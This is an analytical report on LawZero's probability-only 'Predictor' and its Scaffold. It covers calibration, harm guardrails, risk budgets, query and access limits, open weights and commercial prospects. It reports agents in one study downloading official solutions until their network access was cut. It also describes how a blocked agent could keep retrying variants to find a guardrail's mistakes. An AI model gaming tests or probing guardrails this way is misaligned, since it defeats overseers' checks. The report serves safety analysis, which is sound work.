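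*Latent Coherence* contains no programming questions, but other researchers have studied calibration on code. No finite set of examples can test calibration at every level of confidence, so researchers often sort predictions into bins and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains.

This average can hide the errors that matter in a search. Suppose 100 scripts all scored 75%, but 50 of them always work and the other 50 work half the time. About 75 will succeed, so the measured gap is close to zero, even though the score is 25 points too high for half the scripts.

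*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often overconfident, and that developers are more likely to accept insecure code when a model is confident in it. Most earlier studies checked confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, not on whether it is secure. A model could therefore be well calibrated about whether a script renames the photos but badly calibrated about whether it has a security hole.

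*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) applies a coherence check to code by comparing two estimates of whether a program is correct, both taken from the model's own output. One is how often the model writes programs that behave the same way, and the other is how often the program passes tests that the model writes. The two estimates should match, but they did not in experiments with current frontier models.

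Developers can partly correct a model's overconfidence without retraining it, by adjusting its scores to match the success rates of programs whose results they know. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates which parts of a program are likely to be wrong. Its training data came from repairs to model-written code on more than 1,000 problems, checked with hidden tests. For the photo script, these estimates could direct a user to the line that might overwrite something. But such corrections are most reliable for programs similar to those already checked, and a search for the highest score may turn up unusual programs.

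### What this implies for the Predictor

These results show that a generally capable model can still give inconsistent probabilities. The Predictor would not necessarily fail in the same way, because its target, the posterior, obeys the law of total probability exactly, whereas the language models in Potash's test had no training objective that penalised inconsistency. But a partly trained Predictor could still be inconsistent on rare queries.

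They apply more directly to LawZero's short-term plan. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Such a guardrail would start with that model's errors, and LawZero could test the model on Potash's questions before and after fine-tuning to see how many errors remain.

None of this matters much for the holiday photos, because the user can copy the folder, run the script on the copy and look at the result. The estimates matter most when a trial run is impossible, as with an email that can't be unsent. The user then has to rely on the top score among many candidates, which is the score most likely to be too high.

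## Limits on questions, answers and access

A careful user can test a script on copied files and distrust the top score. Since developers can't count on every user to do this, they can withhold some answers, allow only certain questions, make answers coarser or slower, and decide who gets access. All of these limits also make the Predictor less useful to people who mean no harm.

### Withholding answers that could cause harm

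LawZero has worked out the guardrail in more detail than any other limit. For each answer, Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of H, a harmful event that the designers describe in ordinary language, with and without the release:

increase = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld.

If the increase reaches a threshold, the user gets "noprediction". A decrease counts as zero.

LawZero's guardrail measures how much an answer adds to the chance of harm, however high that chance already is. In LawZero's toxin example, the Scaffold withholds the estimate that a recipe has a 55% chance of working, because releasing the estimate has a 30% chance of causing harm. The rule also depends on the chance of harm without the answer, which LawZero doesn't give. If that chance were 1%, the answer would increase the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. If it were 29%, perhaps because the user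 had already tested the recipe, the increase would be only 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would let the answer through.

Log-odds also make the rule strict about rare harms. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues set a floor below which changes in probability don't count. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, the first rise wouldn't count but the second still would.

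The guardrail targets named harms, not coding in general. If the named harm H is a poisoning, the guardrail releases answers that help someone rename photos because they don't make a poisoning more likely. It would also release answers that help someone delete the photos, unless the designers had named that harm too. The paper's examples are much larger harms, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or one actor accumulating too many resources.

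A developer could name a broader harm, such as "somebody runs code that no person has read". The guardrail would then withhold most answers that lead people to run scripts, including good scripts. LawZero hopes people will ask the Predictor whether code is a security risk, and defining the harm this broadly would interfere with that use.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and say that a definition that withstood determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They expect the Predictor to make up for some vagueness. If one plausible reading of H covers a lost database, that reading should raise the estimated harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio relies on the model for this because people can't label enough situations by hand to define a harm through examples.

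The rule also relies on withholding an answer being the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a question about a toxin, but an agent halfway through repairing a database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. Bengio and colleagues say such uses need a safe default action, which somebody has to design for each task.

A guardrail's level of caution is hard to set, as a small experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows. An agent picks one of ten options in each of up to 25 rounds and learns how well each one pays. A payoff above a limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. The experiment ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails, one of which judged every option by the most pessimistic theory that was still plausible. When almost any theory counted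 as plausible, this guardrail rejected nearly every option, so the agent rarely exploded but earned very little. Limiting it to the leading theories made it reject few options, and explosions were frequent.

Too much caution is easier for a developer to notice than a missed harm, because it shows up immediately as "noprediction" on harmless questions, which the developer can count. A missed harm may become apparent only after it has happened, and only if someone can connect it to the answers that contributed.

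### From one answer to thousands

In the same experiment, even with a guardrail that used the true risks, many games ended in explosions when it allowed any option with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. If every round carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

The guardrail for the Predictor has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate condition in Remark 5.28 of their paper on the Predictor's honesty, which sets a fixed limit on how much the guarded releases may raise the log-odds of H in total over the whole deployment.

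Recovering a fifty-line script takes 8,500 answers. If each answer may add 0.01 to the natural log-odds of H, and the increases add up, the total may reach 85. Raising the probability of H from one in a million to 999,999 in a million takes less than 28, so a total of 85 is no practical limit. If the developer instead caps the total at 0.1, which raises the odds of H by about a tenth, an equal share for each answer is about 0.000012.

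Probably no Predictor could measure so small a change. In Potash's test of whether models' probabilities add up, the most coherent model was off by 0.08 on average, nearly 7,000 times the size of the change. Some of this error would cancel, because the two harm estimates describe almost the same situation, but nobody has shown that enough of it would. Rounding could also hide the change. If H has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a change of 0.000012 in log-odds moves that probability by roughly 1 in 100 million. The guardrail would need about 27 binary digits to register it, while 19 are ample for recovering a script.

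Equal shares are also wasteful, since most answers add nothing to H. A developer could instead subtract each answer's predicted increase in H from a total budget and stop when the budget runs out. Questions about holiday photos would then use none of it, while a few questions about toxins might use it all. Bengio and colleagues mention this kind of running budget, along with resets after each session and thresholds that change over time, but leave the design to future work. Resets need particular care because the condition covers the whole deployment. Ten thousand sessions, each with a fresh budget of 0.1, could add up to 1,000.

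For a given list of questions, the increases sum exactly to the total if the developer estimates the harm from each answer by assuming that the user already has the earlier answers and will get no more. Each increase then starts where the last one ended. If the guardrail instead evaluates the third answer as though it were the first, it can miss a harm that arises only from combining the answers.

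*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a budget of this kind for a different problem, the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. The method limits how far the model may depart from a reference model treated as safe. Each token adds a fixed amount to an allowance, and unused amounts carry over. If every token adds 0.1 and the first four use nothing, the fifth may use 0.5. The method measures each departure as a ratio of probabilities. The logarithms of these ratios add up exactly over a text, so the paper can prove that the whole text stays within the total allowance. A guardrail has to estimate effects on the world, so it has no such exact quantity to add.

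A budget also needs a record of past answers. The Predictor doesn't keep one, but the Scaffold can store it and include it in each harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues list the query history as an optional part of the context. Some queries already contain part of this history. Because the Predictor has no memory, a program that recovers a script must send the unfinished script with every query, so the guardrail can estimate what the finished script is likely to do. A coding loop likewise sends its record of earlier actions.

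However, a full history of 8,500 queries at 300 tokens each comes to about 2.5 million tokens, and the Predictor accepts only queries of limited length. The Scaffold would have to summarise the history, and a summary can leave out the detail that matters. Users also lose privacy when a company stores everything they ask.

Researchers have tried several ways to summarize a history of requests as one number. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for AI agents in finance, scores each request and sets the session risk to the new score or a reduced version of the old risk, whichever is higher. If the reduction is 10% per request, the risk stays high after one alarming request: an urgent-sounding request that scores 0.85, followed by a routine one that scores 0.10, leaves it at about 0.77. But a hundred requests that each score 0.10 leave the risk at 0.10. A rule of this kind can't replace a budget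 for small increases because it doesn't add the scores together.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a safety score while a model is writing, with an alarm threshold set to control the monitor's error risks, either on average or with high probability. A developer could apply the same idea to a script that grows one query at a time. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes continually estimating a system's risk from its entire interaction history, with separate risk limits for the data, the hardware and the model. A developer could test either kind of monitor on the Predictor by replaying recorded sessions that ended badly and checking whether the estimated risk rose in time.

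### Which questions to allow

A developer could also refuse whole kinds of question, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest for questions about agents' behaviour. A stricter developer would allow only listed kinds of question, such as those about weather, medicine and finished programs. Users could then no longer recover a script token by token by asking which half of the vocabulary contains the next token. They could still have the Predictor judge scripts written by a chatbot. Banning that too would leave programmers with very little use for the Predictor.

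The list would probably reject some ordinary questions and accept some that serve a forbidden purpose. Users would complain about the mistaken refusals, but the mistaken acceptances might go unnoticed, so the developer would have to read a sample of the accepted questions to find them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke set rules for which questions suit both of their Oracle designs. They assumed an Oracle that would try to escape and looked for ways to make honest answers its best option. Their counterfactual Oracle occasionally has its answer erased, so that an automatic system scores it and no person reads it. The Oracle earns a reward only then, so it can't increase its reward by influencing a reader. But the scoring system must be able to determine the correct answer on its own. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even after the Oracle's answer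 is erased.

The design loses some accuracy when publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Once investors saw a forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw but not for published ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) later moved the erasures into the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users don't lose any real answers.

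A counterfactual Oracle, like the counterfactual questions in LawZero's 2025 proposal, would do almost nothing to stop code from becoming action. Whether the next token of a script is `rename` doesn't depend on who reads the answer, so a user would end up with the same script.

A low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". Suppose they trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two 5-bit messages would be enough, but there are 1,024 possible pairs, and two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous when somebody reads them together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into parts, with people checking each answer before they ask for the next.

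This rule doesn't suit code well, because a single token such as `rename` is neither right nor wrong until the rest of the line exists, whereas a forecast of next week's share prices is easy to check after a week. A developer who followed the rule wouldn't release code in small pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that an Oracle's goal cover only its next answer, so that it won't plan a dangerous series of answers. That isn't enough for the Predictor, because the user can plan the series instead.

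### Coarser and slower answers

Bengio and colleagues define released answers as fractions strictly between 0 and 1 with a fixed number of binary digits. With seven digits, the smallest answer is 1/128, or about 0.8%. An engineer who asked about a one-in-a-million failure would get a figure almost 8,000 times too high. The Scaffold would have to keep full precision for its own harm estimates and round only what it releases.

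Rounding the AI's probability estimates doesn't stop anyone from recovering predictable code, but it would interfere with a coding loop that chooses one action at a time. Suppose 40 actions together raise the chance of finishing a job from 20% to 90%. The average action adds less than two percentage points, so if estimates are rounded to the nearest ten points, a useful action and a useless one will often get the same estimate. Rounding would interfere much less with judging finished scripts, since a good script and a bad one may be 50 points apart. A developer could measure these effects before launch by running a coding loop at several levels of precision and counting the tasks it completes.

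A limit on the number of answers affects the three uses of the Predictor very unevenly.

| Task | Answers needed | At 50 milliseconds each | At 100 a day | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ten finished scripts | 10 | half a second | less than a day | 10 days |
| Choose among 50 actions at each of 40 steps | 2,000 | 100 seconds | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| Recover a fifty-line script token by token | 8,500 | 7 minutes | 85 days | 23 years |

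A limit of 100 answers a day would make it impractical to recover a script token by token, and a forty-step job would take far too long for most purposes. But a programmer could still have the Predictor judge ten scripts every morning, which is how it helps most on difficult tasks. Any daily limit high enough for ordinary questions would also allow this.

A limit of 100 answers a day would severely hinder honest users. A chemist with 100,000 compounds to screen would need almost three years. A guardrail for another company's agent couldn't work under such a limit, because it has to check every action, possibly thousands an hour. A developer would have to grant exceptions to such customers, and the limit's effectiveness would then depend on how well the developer knew them. Accounts that use their full allowance every day on long runs of nearly identical questions would be a sign that someone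 is working around the clock on a single large task.

### Who holds the weights

The guardrail, the query history and the limits on questions, precision and speed are parts of the Scaffold. They work only while users have to go through the developer's service. Anyone with a copy of the network's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the Predictor without the Scaffold.

Companies have released many open-weight language models, which anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Bengio, 2026) explains that users of such models can easily disable any external filter, and that the developer cannot monitor use or enforce rules. Developers also cannot reverse a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI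 has no similar way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

After releasing a model, the developer can look only for indirect signs of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests studying how people abuse similar models offered through a service and examining altered copies that others host publicly, but acknowledges that neither gives a full view. People can also train a released model further. The safety theorem covers the developer's own training process, so it would not apply to the resulting model.

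Some limits can remain after a model is released because they lie in what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues report that removing certain biological topics from the training data can greatly reduce what a model knows about them, although one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Code would be much harder to remove because attacking and defending computers require overlapping knowledge, and whether filtering can separate them is still an open question. A Predictor that knew nothing about scripts also couldn't warn anyone about a harmful one.

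Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claims about the network. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it possible to do independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art system. The Predictor needs this kind of scrutiny more than most models, since its safety case rests on premises that outside researchers could try to refute by searching for dangerous networks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. It favours several layers of protection, including tests before release, gradual deployment and hidden marks that trace a model's output to its source. But it concedes that people can remove a model's built-in safeguards through further training at very little cost.

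It might be better to let approved auditors study the Predictor's weights on the developer's machines while everyone else uses the service. Auditors could then look for dangerous behaviour without taking a copy away. Even releasing an outdated version would carry some risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If a copy leaked, the developer might not find out until it appeared in public.

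A company that restricts access to its own weights does not restrict access to other companies' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer who keeps the Predictor closed therefore withholds only the capabilities that those open-weight models lack.

As long as the developer controls access, it can also require users to identify themselves. A risk budget for each user is meaningful only if the developer knows which questions come from the same person. Identification also lets the developer set different rules for different users, so a hospital laboratory could get an answer about a toxin that an unknown user couldn't. But it excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and it doesn't prevent harm by someone with a respectable identity. If investigators traced an incident to an account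 whose owner didn't exist, the identity checks would have failed.

### Checks before code runs

A developer that offers a complete coding product and runs the scripts on its own machines can add a last check by requiring a person to approve each script before it runs. In the photo example, that person would probably notice a line that switches off the virus scanner, whatever probability the Predictor had given the script.

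If reading the script for each step takes two minutes, approving a forty-step job takes 80 minutes of somebody's time, and reviewers under pressure may start approving scripts without reading them. The developer would see this in the records as approvals that take a few seconds and almost never end in a refusal. The developer could also insert scripts with known faults from time to time and count how many the reviewers catch.

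Running a script first in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no access to real files or the internet, takes less human attention. A person or program then examines what the script did. The details of the isolation matter a great deal. Liu and Han had to cut their agents' network connection because some were downloading the official solutions. A sandbox is also a poor test of actions whose effects depend on the outside world. It can show that a script composes an email correctly but not how the recipient will react. If a script behaves differently on the real machine, the developer knows the test conditions were wrong.

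None of this binds a user who runs code on a private computer. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and then has other software carry out the answers. They proposed a guardrail that checks questions as well as answers and is at least as capable as the AI it guards. They wrote that technical measures alone can't deal with such risks, and called for laws, legal incentives and international treaties. A law could, for example, make whoever runs an unreviewed script liable for any damage it causes.

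| Limit | What it stops | What it costs | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on each answer | Single answers that clearly raise a named harm | Refusals of some harmless questions | Many refusals on harmless test questions, or the harm itself |
| Risk budget with query history | Harm that builds up over many answers | Stored user data, and refusals once the budget runs out | Replayed sessions end badly without a rise in estimated risk |
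| List of permitted questions | Token-by-token recovery of code | Unusual but legitimate questions | Forbidden uses in a sample of accepted questions |
| Counterfactual answers | Forecasts that serve to influence their readers | Accuracy when publication changes the outcome | Published forecasts are persistently wrong |
| Lower precision | Fine comparisons between next steps | Useful estimates of rare events | A test loop completes as many tasks as before |
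| Lower rate | Token-by-token recovery and long coding loops | Large scientific searches and busy guardrails | Accounts at their daily limit with near-identical questions |
| Private weights | Use of the Predictor without the Scaffold | Independent research | A copy appears in public |
| Identified users | Anonymous misuse | Privacy | An incident leads to a false identity |
| Human approval | Scripts that a reader can recognise as harmful | Reviewers' time | Approvals within seconds, or missed test scripts |
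| Sandbox | Damage that a trial run reveals | Delay and extra computing | Different behaviour on the real machine |

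## Whether a probability-only product can compete

The developer would lose customers under most of the limits in the previous section, and how many would depend on what the customers want to buy. A probability such as 0.93 is of little use to a firm that wants a finished program, but a firm that has to decide whether an AI agent may delete a database is already looking for one.

### Buyers who want finished software

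In 2026 GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work using AI agents. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. At $200,000 a year per person, a team of eight would have cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million over that time.

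A Predictor could not have replaced those agents, because it only estimates probabilities and the job required writing the 800,000 lines. It might have estimated how likely each new module was to behave like the old one, but programmers have little need for such estimates in a rewrite, since they can run both versions on the same input and compare the results.

Most coding jobs are far smaller and cost almost nothing. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 92% of the SWE-bench Verified problems at about two cents each. When a good test exists, a customer can generate and test another attempt for about two cents, so an estimate of the probability that the first attempt will work can't be worth much more than that.

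### The overhead of recovered code

A customer could still try to get the code out of the Predictor by repeatedly halving the vocabulary until one token is left. This takes 17 queries per token, while a language model needs one pass through its network. But every query must contain the task and the script so far, so the actual overhead depends on how much of that text the network has to process again.

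Suppose the task description has 300 tokens, the script has 500, and each question about half the vocabulary adds 20. Suppose also that the Predictor is the same kind and size of network as today's language models.

| Method | Passes through a network | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the script | 500 | 800 |
| Recovery from the Predictor, nothing saved between queries | 8,500 | 4.8 million |
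| Recovery from the Predictor, with caching | 8,500 | 171,000 |
| A language model writes one script and the Predictor judges it | 501 | 1,620 |

Caching means saving the network's calculations for the part of the input that stays the same, so that it only has to process the 20 new tokens in each query. This cuts the overhead from about 6,000 times the tokens to about 210 times. The true overhead with caching is probably between 17 and 210 times, because a network can read 20 known tokens in one pass. Caching wouldn't change any answer, so a Predictor with no memory could still use it. But the developer decides whether to cache, and one who charges by the query could keep the savings.

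Even at 17 times the cost, GitHub's AI bill would have been about $2 million, roughly what the team of eight would have cost. This estimate is somewhat too high, because part of the bill paid for reading files and test output, and recovery doesn't multiply that part. The option in the last row of the table is much cheaper, because an outside model writes the code at the usual price and one verdict from the Predictor only doubles the tokens.

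Nobody is likely to build a business on code recovered from the Predictor's probabilities. Even if Bengio and colleagues are right that next-token probabilities are recoverable, the recovered text would be too expensive to sell. Recovery would make commercial sense only if it produced programs that no model on the market could write.

### Buyers who want a judgement

Some investors already expect companies to pay for forecasts. In April 2026, Sooth Labs, a startup founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The company plans to help businesses estimate the likelihood of geopolitical and market events. Its backers include Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Their investment is weaker evidence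 of demand than sales would be.

There is also a market for screening what AI models do. Fortune (2026) reports that White Circle, a Paris company that has raised $11 million, makes software that sits between a company's users and its AI models and checks inputs and outputs against the company's own rules. Its backers include OpenAI's head of developer experience and a co-founder of Mistral, the French AI company. Precedence Research forecasts that annual sales of AI trust, risk and security products will grow nearly 500% to US$21 billion by 2035, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. That implies a market of a little under US$4 billion now. For comparison, investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026, though a valuation doesn't measure the same thing as annual sales.

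A calibrated probability has a real advantage for screening over a filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", because customers can set the threshold themselves. If stopping an action costs c and the harm it might do costs L, a customer should stop the action when

p > c / L,

where p is the probability of harm. Suppose that stopping an agent costs $5 of somebody's time and a wiped database costs $50,000. The threshold is then 1 in 10,000. Another customer with a less valuable database would choose a higher one. This only works if the estimates are precise, so rounding them to hinder coding loops would spoil the product for both customers.

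Accuracy matters even more because harmful actions are rare. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one is harmful, a guardrail that wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones produces about 100 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy one person full time. If the guardrail wrongly stopped only 0.1%, the reviews would take 50 minutes. Many companies would probably pay for that difference. Speed also matters, because 10,000 checks take about eight minutes in total at 50 milliseconds each, but almost 14 hours with the slower method that uses the Explainer.

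### Choosing experiments

Science is the other large market LawZero has in mind. Bengio and colleagues list three uses for Scientist AI in their 2025 proposal: helping human scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. They argue that people can turn probabilities into experimental designs without using an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

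One standard way to do this is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information:

expected information = H(theory) − average H(theory given the result).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a crop is failing because of either a fungus or a lack of zinc, with even odds, so H starts at 1 bit. If a farmer sprays one plot with fungicide, it recovers with probability 0.9 if the cause is a fungus and 0.1 if it is a lack of zinc. If the farmer waits for a dry week instead, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The spray test reduces H by 0.53 bits on average and the dry week by 0.03, so the spray test is worth choosing even if it costs ten times as much. The farmer needs only these four probabilities to compare the tests, and they are the kind of answer the Predictor gives.

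Somebody still has to think of the tests and ask for the comparison. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that a Scientist AI with two equally good theories would average over both rather than look for an experiment to decide between them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that this kind of judgement is valuable. Language models designed experiments and drew conclusions in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences between the models came from their judgement and not their programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. At that ratio, a result that cost the best expert $1 million in computing would have cost about $435,000 with the model.

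That is a large saving from choosing well, but the models in *TasteVal* weren't probability-only. They also invented experiments and wrote up conclusions in ordinary text. A Predictor would only do the ranking, and the result doesn't separate the value of ranking from the value of having good ideas. The experiments also ran in sequence, so each result could inform the next design. To match this performance, a probability-only product would need a person or a program to use each result to design the next experiment.

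General models are also improving fast. The efficiency Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a specialised product that arrives a year late has to make up a 16-fold gap in efficiency.

Scale AI's SciPredict benchmark tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of natural science experiments before anyone pays to run them. This task would suit the Predictor well, since forecasting a result doesn't require any action.

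A Predictor would have to beat ordinary chatbots at all of this, because a chatbot can also give a probability. In Potash's test, the better models were off by about eight percentage points for probabilities near 50%. LawZero's main selling point is that no hidden motive would influence its estimates. A customer who sees only the answers can't check this, so customers may compare products by price and accuracy and pay nothing extra for honesty.

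Screening other AIs is the most likely exception. If an agent might be trying to get a harmful action approved, a guardrail built by the same company in the same way may share the agent's goals or blind spots. A buyer worried about this has reason to want a checker that was trained differently, even if it is no more accurate on average.

### Branwen's argument that agents win

The writer Gwern Branwen made the classic case against products of this kind in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that people could build a "tool AI" that works out the options and leaves the user to act, just as Google Maps proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. Branwen gave two reasons why agents would outcompete such tools.

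A probability-only product has an economic disadvantage because a person must approve each step before it runs. As the tool gets faster, waiting for that person takes up a larger share of the total time. In the photo example, a person takes 80 minutes to approve forty scripts, while the Predictor takes less than two minutes to produce estimates for the same forty steps. A competitor who drops the approvals finishes much sooner and saves the reviewer's wages. Users therefore have a constant incentive to connect the tool's answers directly to actions.

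The other reason is that a tool may be less intelligent than an agent, as well as slower. Branwen pointed out that actions are useful in learning and thinking as well as in the outside world. A system can choose which examples to learn from, which calculation to spend more time on, when to look something up, and which experiment to run next. A system that learns to make these choices well should become better even at pure prediction than one that passively takes in a fixed dataset.

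Events since 2016 mostly support the economic half of the argument. Companies first sold chatbots that wrote code for people to copy, then connected them to the command line. mini-SWE-agent made that connection in 100 lines of Python. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that profit and military rivalry favour more autonomous AI, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion US dollars. They see global coordination as the only way out of the resulting race, and hope this will be easier if a safer kind of AI offers many of the same benefits.

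Bengio and colleagues answer the objection more directly in their 2026 paper on the Predictor, where they say the Scaffold can search and use tools to improve the Predictor's answers. The training data also include records of how people used tools, so the Predictor can learn to anticipate what a tool would return, which might sometimes make calling the tool unnecessary.

This answers part of Branwen's second argument, because a Scaffold that looks up the right document gets most of the benefit of choosing what to read. But the dataset is still fixed, and the ban on training the Predictor through interaction still applies. If trial and error in the world is the best way to learn programming or research, Scientist AI will fall behind at those tasks. Nobody knows how large this handicap is. Bengio and colleagues treat competitive accuracy separately from safety, and their case for it rests on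 its own unproved premises, so the safety theorem could hold for a Predictor that is too inaccurate to compete.

The reply to the economic argument is a concession, because a customer who buys a Scaffold that can act without waiting for a person has bought an agent.

### What customers may add

A developer can sell the same Predictor under very different terms. Looser terms attract more customers, and they also remove more of the protection.

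| What the customer may do | Likely customers | What the terms still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a limited number of questions and read the answers | Analysts and researchers | Long coding loops and token-by-token recovery |
| Check another model's actions before they happen | Companies that run agents | Use of the Predictor to choose among actions, if the developer can tell the difference |
| Send unlimited queries from the customer's own program | Software developers | Nothing in the customer's program |
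| Use a complete agent that the developer runs | Anyone who now buys an agent | Actions that fail the developer's own checks |

The second row is close to LawZero's plan, and its weak point is the condition at the end. An agent whose action is blocked can keep proposing new versions, which amounts to searching for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 100 different versions has about a 1% chance of getting one through. A developer could limit retries, but customers would complain that their agents kept getting stuck.

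Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to Scientist AI will have to be "restricted and regulated". For the general public, they think it might be enough to accept only queries in factual syntax and to refuse questions about how agents would behave.

The rule about agents would bar most of the geopolitical and market questions that Sooth Labs wants to answer, because governments, central banks and investors are all agents. A drug company could ask whether a compound binds to a protein but not whether a rival will launch a competing drug. The developer could sell exemptions to known customers, but those are also the customers with the money and staff to build loops. The rules would not affect scoring, because "this script renames every file" is a statement of fact about a program.

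### LawZero's money and progress

LawZero doesn't yet have to support itself through sales. It started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised over US$35 million by the time it received a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI, according to LawZero (2026).

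The largest sum came on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, describes the money as secured, but LawZero (2026) announced it as "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be lower. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

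Patriquin reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, expected about 100 within a year and well over 300 later. At C$250,000 per person per year, salaries for 300 people alone would use up the full C$300 million in four years. That sum is generous for a research institute but modest for an organisation that may need to train models as capable as the ones it wants to check.

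LawZero has not yet decided on a product, and Catherine Saine, a vice-president there, told Patriquin that she saw several possible routes. The immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Saine also imagines partnerships in which companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, build LawZero's method into their own products, and perhaps eventually a new model that could be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. A guardrail can output only probabilities, but an alternative to ChatGPT would have to write text and probably code, so that product as a whole would no longer be restricted to probability estimates.

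By early December 2026, LawZero had not shown a working Predictor or published a benchmark result for one. In late November, its research page featured the proposals for Scientist AI and an experiment in which LawZero researchers found that ordinary language models could detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activity. That experiment may matter for safety, but it didn't measure how well a Predictor forecasts. LawZero writes that the assumptions behind the design would benefit from empirical stress-testing. It plans the first product demonstrations for 2027, and they will be the first real evidence on whether the Predictor can compete.

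A useful demonstration would compare the guardrail with an ordinary frontier model on the same questions, at the same cost per check and false-alarm rate. If the frontier model caught as many harmful actions, most companies would have little reason to switch to the guardrail.

### Policies that would change the incentives

Public money lets LawZero keep restrictions that a company might drop to win customers. Riehl reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. But two governments are now by far its largest backers, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the investment strengthens the country's own AI capacity. A funder with that aim might eventually ask for a product that can do more. Public money also doesn't give anyone else a reason to use what LawZero builds.

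Liability for the damage their agents cause would give companies a reason to buy a guardrail. Suppose a company's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage to other people, an expected loss of $100,000. A guardrail that halves the risk prevents $50,000 of expected damage a year. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, the guardrail saves it just $10,000 a year, so it won't buy one that costs $30,000 a year. The purchase pays for itself once the company has to pay for at least 60% of the damage.

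Insurance could work in the same direction. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses that AI causes. If they covered only companies that used a tested guardrail, they would have to find out which guardrails work, and they could demand training records that ordinary customers never see. Andrew Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, says drivers trust bridges because an engineer signed the drawings and inspectors check the work, and that AI has no equivalent yet. This kind of certification could solve LawZero's problem of selling honesty that customers can't observe.

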